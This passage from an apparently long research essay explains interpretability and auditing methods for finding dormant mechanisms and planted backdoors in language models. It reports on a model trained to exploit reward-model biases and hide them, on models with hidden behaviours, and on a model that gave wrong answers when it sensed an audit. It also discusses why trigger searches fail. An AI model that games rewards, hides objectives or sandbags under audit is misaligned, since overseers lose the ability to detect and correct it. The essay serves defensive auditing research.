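A mechanism can also be inactive on one kind of prompt and active on almost every prompt of another kind. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score responses during training, and to hide this. The biases came from documents about a fictional study. According to them, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and legal answers that tell the user to call the emergency services. Four human teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

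Lindsey and colleagues later traced this model with a transcoder trained on pretraining text, including the fictional documents, but no conversations. They found a channel that fired almost exclusively on text about the study or its biases. When they formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations between a human and an assistant, the channel fired on all of them. Without the formatting, it fired on one, a request for a poem, which is related to one of the biases.

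Five related channels followed the same pattern. Three of them never fired on the unformatted prompts, but fired on 68%, 92% and 100% of the same questions in conversation format. By the rule of three, their rate on unformatted prompts is below about 3%. That bound is valid, but someone who had tested only plain text would have badly misjudged how the model behaves as an assistant.

The behaviour needs a second cue. In the attribution graph for a poem, the bias channels and a group of poetry channels together activate channels for adding something to a finished text. The conversation format is the gated function's first cue, and the request for a poem is its second. Ablating the bias channels might therefore change very little in a conversation that none of the biases applies to.

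Suppressing the bias channels had large effects when both cues were present. It lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, it reduced the share of samples in which the model went on to mention the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and the share mentioning voting, another of the biases, from 56% to 0%. For the chocolate bias, by contrast, most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary recipe channels, probably because the model had been directly trained to show this bias. Suppressing the bias channels still changed its answer to "vegetables".

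Lindsey and colleagues knew the hidden objective before they started, so their results don't show how easily an auditor would have found it.

### Auditing from the outside

Some methods try to uncover the model's objective using only the text it writes. In one, the model writes the user's next message, and in another, it continues a passage that describes the assistant in the third person. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites the original audit's results for both. The model-written user messages revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and the third-person passages did in 11.4%.

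Even at these low rates, an auditor would need only about 250 samples of the first kind, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer. Recognising that answer among the others is harder. In Sheshadri and colleagues' example, the third-person passage already mentions chocolate in recipes, so the auditor must have noticed a symptom first.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and found that both methods almost never worked in 100 samples each. That many samples are enough to rule out a success rate of 11.4%, but a method that works 1.2% of the time would fail all 100 times in about 30% of such experiments. The replication is therefore good evidence that the third-person method works less well on the new model, but much weaker evidence about the other method.

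Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model with a standard SAE that had not been trained on the documents about the biases. Among the 20 most active channels at the start of the assistant's reply, they found one that also fired when the model exploited a bias, for example by writing unnecessary decimal places or recommending a film. In the original Llama model, the same channel fires mainly on technical and scientific text, so a label based on ordinary text would have given an auditor little reason to investigate it. They knew what the biases were, and say they're unsure whether the channel would have helped an auditing team.

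A larger comparison suggests that varied prompts can help more than reading channels on a few generic prompts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the model doesn't readily admit to. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, usually with the help of one extra tool. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 58.0% with a tool that used a second model to generate varied texts for the model under test to continue.

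In *AuditBench*, the SAE tool gave little benefit for any type of model. It showed the investigator which channels were active on 50 generic prompts. By the rule of three, a behaviour could affect up to about 6% of such prompts and still plausibly appear on none of the 50. But this may not be why the tool helped so little. *AuditBench* also reports that the investigator sometimes made little use of a tool or couldn't separate useful evidence from noise.

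The gains from varied texts may also overstate how often those texts triggered the behaviour itself. The gains were largest, with success reaching 86.6%, for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Some of those models may have repeated what the documents said instead of exhibiting the behaviour.

Two behaviours in the same benchmark show the effect of coverage more clearly. One tool gave the investigator transcripts of conversations based on 106 fixed scenarios. With this tool, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. For a behaviour related to animal welfare, the number of successful runs fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the tool. The scenarios brought out the deference better and apparently drew the investigator's attention away from the animal welfare behaviour.

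Channels can still help researchers decide what to test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that used interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by prompting the model.

### Searching for an input that activates a channel

Researchers usually find a channel by writing a prompt about its concept, which works only for concepts they have thought of. Templeton and colleagues mainly used this strategy in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). For example, they looked at the channels most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" and found one for the bridge itself, one for the word in several languages, and one for famous landmarks.

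The alternative is to start with the channel and search for a text that activates it. An algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) starts with a prompt, often a random one, and uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would raise the channel's activation. It then tries a sample of them, keeps the best, and repeats. The result is often gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which looks for prompts that maximise

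channel activation − λ × average surprise per token

where the surprise is low for text that the language model finds likely. A larger λ gives more natural text but usually a weaker activation.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested such searches on 205 channels from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. When only reasonably fluent prompts were counted, EPO produced a stronger activation than the best example from a text collection for 95% of channels. GPT-4o, which was given those examples and a description of the channel, did so for only 17%. The search also corrected some labels. For example, one channel with a misleading description turned out to fire mostly on the number 1.

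These results may not carry over to the channels that matter most for dormant mechanisms. Graham and colleagues left out channels that fire on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens, and they compared the search with texts on which each channel was already known to fire. A channel that doesn't fire on any available prompt is harder to search for because its activation stays at zero under small changes, so the search has to maximise the pre-activation instead.

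*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) improved the search by starting from several promising prompts and developing them separately. Across 486 Gemma-2-2B channels, it reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% and higher than EPO on 78.6%. GCG beat EPO on 63% of channels, whereas Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92%. But Graham and colleagues counted only fluent prompts, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency and gave GCG six separate attempts.

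A search takes about 80 seconds per channel on one graphics processor, so covering all 16,384 channels of one dictionary would take about 15 days. This is feasible, but the prompts are only about ten tokens long, so they may not activate a channel that needs a longer context.

Searches also get stuck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly from the same starting prompt on a set of mostly difficult channels, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the channel's highest known activation. Channels that respond to a single rare token are among the hardest targets, because a nearly correct prompt may provide no information about which token is missing.

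### Searching for a hidden trigger

Graham and colleagues also searched for the triggers of planted backdoors, using the unwanted output as the target. In three of the models, the trigger was a password of one, two or three tokens. EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never found the longer ones. According to Graham and colleagues, a search that changes one token at a time gets no signal until the whole password is in place.

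The gated function has the same problem. Adding either cue alone doesn't change the output y, so a search that tries to increase y gets no guidance from the first cue. The search can instead try to increase u + v − 1.5, the quantity inside the gate. The first cue raises this quantity from −1.5 to −0.5, and the second raises it to 0.5. A target inside the mechanism can therefore guide the search before the output changes.

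Graham and colleagues found something similar with a model that deliberately gave wrong answers when a prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. When the search targeted the wrong answers, it never found prompts that resembled the trigger. They then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger and used the probe's direction as the target. The new prompts were much closer to the trigger and produced the wrong answers nearly 100% of the time.

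Training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have. An SAE channel could replace the probe if the dictionary has a suitable one, but the auditor would have to find it among thousands of others. The auditor could search for prompts that activate each channel in turn, then run the resulting list of unusual prompts through the model. A change in the model's behaviour might reveal the backdoor. It is not known whether this works on triggers absent from the SAE's training data, and the results of Antoun and colleagues are not encouraging.

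In some of the backdoored models, EPO produced the unwanted behaviour without the trigger, for example by changing the question or the task. Such results are useful for finding failures, but an auditor might wrongly conclude that EPO had found the hidden mechanism.

### What a negative result supports

A silent channel limits how often a mechanism runs only if the channel would have detected it. Suppose the channel fires on a share s of the prompts on which the mechanism runs. The bound on the mechanism's rate is then

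p < 3 / (N × s)

For the 24,576 dashboard prompts, this gives a bound of 1 in 8,192 if s is 1, 1 in 4,096 if s is 0.5, and about 1 in 820 if s is 0.1. If the channel never responds to the mechanism, there is no bound. Researchers can estimate s for mechanisms they can trigger, but they have to assume a value for unknown ones.

The same arithmetic applies to interventions. If ablating a channel has no measurable effect on any of 300 independent prompts, the channel probably matters on fewer than 1% of prompts of that kind. The average effect is less informative. If ablation changes the output by 2 on one prompt in 1,000 and by nothing on the rest, the average change is 0.002, which looks negligible. Researchers looking for rare mechanisms should therefore also report the largest effect on any single prompt.

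A small set of well-chosen prompts can be more likely to trigger a rare mechanism than a much larger random sample. Suppose a mechanism runs on one prompt in a million overall, but on one in 100 requests for legal advice. About 300 such requests would give a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, while random sampling would need about three million prompts. If none of the 300 triggers it, the resulting upper bound on how often it runs applies only to requests for legal advice.

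A failed search for an activating input doesn't give a bound of this kind, because the prompts it tries aren't a random sample. Its value as evidence depends on how often the same search finds known triggers of similar difficulty. A failed EPO search for a password of two or three tokens is therefore almost no evidence that none exists, since EPO never found the ones that Graham and colleagues knew were there.

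A mechanism that very rarely switches on may still be open to misuse. If the phrase that triggers it occurs in one web page in a billion, random sampling will almost certainly miss it, but someone who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt.

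## Evidence from the weights

A dormant mechanism does not show in the activations, but it is still in the weights. For example, someone reading the formula of the gated function would see that the two cues together open the gate, even if no prompt contained both. In a language model, it is hard to find parts of the weights that a person can read this way.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

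SAE channels are the obvious parts to start with, but they may describe patterns that the rest of the model doesn't use, because an SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations.

Suppose a small network computes the absolute value of a number. One neuron passes on positive numbers, and another passes on negative numbers with the sign removed, so 3 gives (3, 0) and −3 gives (0, 3). The next layer adds the two activations. An SAE would learn one channel for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. Both labels would be accurate, but the next layer discards the sign. Its output depends only on the activations along the direction (1, 1), and the SAE has no channel for that direction.

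An SAE can also merge concepts that the model keeps apart. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. The two colours have directions b (blue) and r (red), and the two shapes have directions s (square) and c (circle). All four are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for a blue square is b + s, which an SAE can represent in two ways:

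Colour and shape: b with activation 1, and s with activation 1, for a total of 2

Combination: (b + s)/√2 with activation √2, for a total of about 1.4

This is the same trade-off as in absorption, and the combined dictionary is sparser. With four combined channels and a JumpReLU threshold of 1, exactly one channel fires for each object. For example, the "blue square" channel has a pre-activation of 1.4 on a blue square, 0.7 on a blue circle or a red square, and 0 on a red circle. Changing the strength of the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly and the combined one always has the lower penalty. A shortage of channels might help, since 100 colours and 100 shapes would need 10,000 combined channels but only 200 separate ones.

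The merged channels are most misleading on new combinations. If the SAE's training data had contained no red circles, the SAE would have only the other three channels, and all three would be zero on a red circle. The model would still process the red circle normally, because it reads "red" and "circle" separately.

We can detect the mistake from the weights. A later component that reads along b has a dot product of 0.7 with both "blue" channels and 0 with both "red" ones, so it must respond to colour regardless of shape.

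Weights alone are not enough to determine what a computation is about. They can show exactly how a classifier separates A from B, but nobody can judge whether the classifier is safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights might be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another. Language models partly avoid this problem because their inputs and outputs are tokens, whose meanings people already know.

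### Reading a channel's role from its directions

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use these known ends to interpret SAE channels without running a prompt. For a channel with encoder direction e and decoder direction d, they compute two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

input score = e · (the token's embedding)

output score = norm(d) · (the token's output vector)

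To get a token's logit, the model rescales the final residual stream (norm) and then multiplies it with the token's output vector. A high input score suggests that the token activates the channel, and a high output score suggests that the channel raises the token's logit. For one channel in Gemma-2-9B, the tokens with the highest output scores include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

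Multiplying the rescaled d by the query matrix of a head in the next attention layer shows how the channel changes what a token attends to. Multiplying it by the head's key matrix shows how the channel changes the attention the token receives. The dot product of one channel's query vector and another's key vector, divided by a constant, gives their attention score. Kamath and colleagues multiply a similar quantity by the two channels' activations when they trace a prompt.

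Liu and Deng count a channel as tied to a coherent group of tokens if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores of its top 100 tokens are concentrated on a few of them. None of these three measures has a natural cutoff, so they take the cutoffs from the median channel in one layer and apply them to all layers. For output scores, they use the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and for input scores, an early layer. The table shows how the average share of channels that pass all three tests changes with the percentile used for the cutoffs.

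| Model | Scores | 25th percentile (lenient) | 50th percentile (chosen) | 75th percentile (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Output | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Input | 48.8% | 24.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Output | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Input | 44.9% | 25.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Output | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Input | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.2% |

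The headline figure of about a quarter therefore depends as much on the cutoff as on the models. The pattern across layers is more reliable, especially for the output scores, where the ranking of layers barely changes between the lenient and strict cutoffs. In both Gemma models, the share is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama, channels with coherent input tokens are common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model, whereas the share with coherent output tokens starts near zero and exceeds 50% in the last layer.

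Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the models' vocabularies. Gemma uses the same matrix for embeddings and output vectors, while Llama uses separate ones. In Gemma, a channel that recognises "ice" will therefore also tend to look as though it promotes "ice". If Gemma's early channels have the same function as Llama's, many of those at the start of its U-shaped curve probably recognise tokens rather than predict them.

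### Testing the predictions on prompts

A coherent list of tokens doesn't prove that the channel affects those tokens when the model runs. To test this, Liu and Deng took up to 100 channels that passed the output test from each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each channel, they ran the model on the Neuronpedia text that activates it most strongly, cut off where the channel peaks, and ablated the channel. They repeated this with a second channel from the same layer that fired at the same position but failed all three criteria. Ablating the channel that passed changed the logit of its top token more than ablating the one that failed in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the channels that passed and 0.02 to 0.13 for those that failed.

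The comparison favours the first group in two ways. First, Liu and Deng scored both ablations on the first channel's top token, and there is no particular reason to expect the second channel to affect that token. They also measured the change in the whole prediction, which avoids this problem, and the first group still had much larger effects. The second advantage is harder to correct for. The two channels had decoder directions of nearly the same length, but Liu and Deng don't appear to have matched their activations. If the first channel is at its peak of 50 and the second is at 5, the first ablation removes ten times as much.

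The test also reintroduces prompts. It covers only channels for which Neuronpedia has an activating text, and uses only the text that activates each channel most strongly. It therefore provides no evidence about channels that were silent throughout the sample, where a method without prompts would be most useful.

Liu and Deng point out that ablation can't test the input scores, because it removes what a channel writes, not what it reads. They support the input scores by reporting that another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, usually classified the same token lists as coherent. That confirms that the lists make sense, but not that the tokens activate the channel. Researchers could check this by running the model under study on those tokens.

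This check could be useful for channels that have never fired. If such a channel's input scores are highest for a group of chemical names, a researcher can test it with prompts about those chemicals. But only 8.9% of Llama's channels have coherent input tokens by the chosen standard, and nearly all of them are in early layers. A channel that detects a long conversation or a particular kind of request would probably have no coherent input tokens.

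### Channels that direct attention

A channel may have no coherent tokens because its role is to direct attention. Liu and Deng looked for such channels by simulating attention between every pair of channels in a dictionary. They call a channel a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten other channels receive more than 95% of its attention. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of channels are query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. A key hub receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten channels that attend to it most. Key hubs are rarer, making up 6% of channels in Gemma-2-9B and under 1% in Llama.

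The simulation treats each token as if it had a single active channel and divides attention among all the channels in the dictionary. In a real prompt, each token has many active channels, and attention is divided only among the tokens in that prompt. Many of the simulated channel pairs may never occur in text.

Ablating a query specialist changed its head's attention more than ablating a comparison channel did in 93–100% of pairs, and ablating a key hub did so in 88–98%. These tests again used top-activating prompts and matched the comparison channels only on the length of their decoder directions. Ablating a key hub also had a small effect, typically changing the average attention its token received by 0.003 or less.

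Some of the evidence doesn't depend on these tests. In the Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers. This matches the architecture, which alternates between layers that attend to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate this way, and the pattern is absent there. So the weights contain information about how the model routes attention, even if the role of a single channel is uncertain.

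### Connections between channels

The projections so far describe one channel at a time, or pairs within one attention layer. A mechanism such as the gate also depends on how earlier channels feed later ones. For the cross-layer transcoders behind attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight from a source channel s to a target channel t as

V = (sum of the directions that s writes before t reads) · (encoder direction of t)

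Unlike the weights in an attribution graph, V covers only the direct path through the residual stream, so it is the same on every prompt.

A large virtual weight may never have any effect. For example, if French poetry never appears together with faulty Python code, nothing in training pushes down the weight between a channel for one and a channel for the other. When millions of channels share a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, and researchers call the resulting connections interference. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a channel that promotes names of games, many led to channels with no clear relation to games.

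*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found that, in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to any output token promotes "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this connection can only make the model's predictions worse.

### Filtering out interference

Ameisen and colleagues filter the connections by how often the two channels fire together. Their main measure, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), multiplies the virtual weight by an average of the source's activation that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

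TWERA = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here E is the average over tokens in a sample of text. The table shows the effect on four invented connections from one source channel. The source has an activation of 2 whenever it fires, and each target also has a constant activation when it fires.

| Target | V | Share of the target's firings that coincide with the source's | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0% | 0 |
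| B | 0.5 | 2% | 0.02 |
| C | 0.3 | 50% | 0.3 |
| D | 0.02 | 100% | 0.04 |

The largest virtual weight drops out. This kind of filtering also made the list for the channel that promotes names of games much easier to interpret. But D now ranks above B, although D's virtual weight is 25 times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases and concluded that TWERA does more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that TWERA's dependence on a particular dataset limits its reliability as a weight-based method.

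TWERA also handles suppression badly. The better a source suppresses its target, as the known-answer channels did in the Michael Jordan example, the less often the two fire together, so the filter discards effective suppressive connections.

The problem is worse for dormant mechanisms, because a connection that matters only on an unseen prompt looks the same as interference. In both cases, two channels have a large virtual weight but never fire together in the sample. Suppose the gate in the gated function is itself a channel. Its connections from U and V would be visible in the weights, but if the sample never contained both cues, the gate would never fire. TWERA would then be 0/0, and a researcher would have no grounds for keeping the connections.

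*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* instead estimates how much each connection in a model changes its predictions. It expands the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, transcoder channels and outputs, and averages each connection's estimated effect over 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% of connections with the smallest effects increased the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07. The size of a virtual weight was a much poorer guide to which connections could be removed without raising the loss much.

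Pruning by this average can keep a rare connection if its trigger appears even once in the sample. A connection that changes the prediction by 1 nat on a single token out of 537 million has an average effect of about 1.9 billionths of a nat, which is about 15 times the cutoff for removing 70% of connections. But if the trigger isn't in the sample, the connection's average effect is zero unless it also affects other predictions there.

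Even after filtering, tens of millions of connections remain in this one-layer model. In a random sample, 47.6% of all connections reduced the loss on average, though not all of these effects were statistically clear. The paper concludes that researchers need a better set of units, rather than a better filter.

Ameisen and colleagues had more success by restricting the analysis to one subject. They took the transcoder channels active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers below 100, and examined the virtual weights between them. Most connections made sense. Channels that detect a particular number feed channels that act like entries in an addition table, and these feed channels for properties of the sum. The account of 36 + 59 therefore extends to other sums. But they used the prompts to choose the channels, so the analysis could miss a mechanism that affects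 fewer than 10 of the sums.

Reading connections also requires a dictionary with channels for the mechanism. In the study of language-switching backdoors, SAEs trained without the triggers left most of the trigger's signal in the reconstruction error at one layer. Virtual weights between channels could not have revealed that part of the mechanism. These methods can compute a connection without a prompt, but they still depend on the text used to train the dictionary.

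### Splitting the weights themselves

Another approach divides the model's parameters directly instead of using a dictionary of activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

The first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, was impractical for language models. Each component was as large as the whole network, and according to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the method recovered known mechanisms in toy models only for a narrow range of settings. That paper introduced a method that uses much smaller pieces, and also tested it on toy models. Later work applied the newer method to one layer of GPT-2 Small.

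Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model. It has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is far smaller than the models in most SAE studies. They write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads from the activation along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. It resembles a channel, with v as the encoder direction and u as the decoder direction, but it has no threshold of its own. The subcomponents and a remainder, Δ, sum exactly to the original matrix.

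A second network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. A piece with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Training favors low importance, but it also weakens the supposedly unimportant pieces to check that the output stays the same, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that does the most damage. In the network that ignores a number's sign, the final matrix responds only to the direction (1, 1), so one piece is enough.

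The search for damaging combinations helps when one cause can back up another, as with the two activations whose sum is capped at 1. If the importance network marked both as removable, the search would remove them together and the output would fall to 0, so at least one must count as important. But training also rewards low importance, so the result may include only one of them.

The decomposition has 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 are in regular use, and 205 are needed at a typical token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces without the remainder Δ. The last column is the share of the model's original training compute that would give the same loss.

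| Pieces kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with the SAE on GPT-4, which recovered about 10% when it replaced the activations at only one layer. They acknowledge that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

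The pieces are less independent than the method is meant to make them. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of unimportant pieces to remove, the model's predictions differed from the original by 0.83 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two predictions are. After 160 steps, the difference was 25 nats, and the predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but the importance scores don't guarantee that every combination of unimportant pieces is safe to remove.

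In the attention layers, the decomposition finds pieces that span several heads, such as a pair that together detect "it" followed by a verb like "is". Bushnaq and colleagues altered the direction that one piece writes, and this changed the model's predictions of emoticons as they intended. That result is good evidence that they had understood the piece.

### Whether a decomposition would contain a dormant mechanism

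The pieces and the remainder Δ add up to the original matrices, so a dormant mechanism must be somewhere among them, but it may not be identifiable. The importance scores come from activations on the training text. If none of that text triggers the mechanism, its weights can have importance 0 everywhere, and nothing in training favors collecting them into one readable piece. They may be scattered over many pieces or left in Δ.

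Rare mechanisms pose a similar problem. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as alive if its average importance exceeds one in a million. A piece that is fully needed, but only at one token in two million, would fall below that limit. Almost 29,000 of the 38,912 pieces fall below it. Most of them may do nothing, but we can't tell from average importance whether a piece is useless or just very rarely needed.

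So the choice of text still matters. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a narrow subset of data to save compute, but note that this wouldn't find all the pieces. Using the full training data gives the best chance of finding a planted backdoor, if the auditor has access to the data and the trigger occurs in it often enough.

According to a comment in the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would also struggle to separate two circuits that the model always uses at the same time. Two dormant mechanisms are an extreme case, because the sample contains no uses of either one to tell them apart. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* predicts interference between the pieces of a parameter decomposition too, so tracing connections between pieces could have the same problem as tracing them between channels.

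The announcement of the work, read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In the paper, the researchers are more cautious and expect larger models to require further improvements. A useful test for dormant mechanisms wouldn't need a larger model. Researchers could plant a backdoor in a small model, decompose the model using only text without the trigger, and check whether someone who hasn't been told the trigger can find the pieces responsible.
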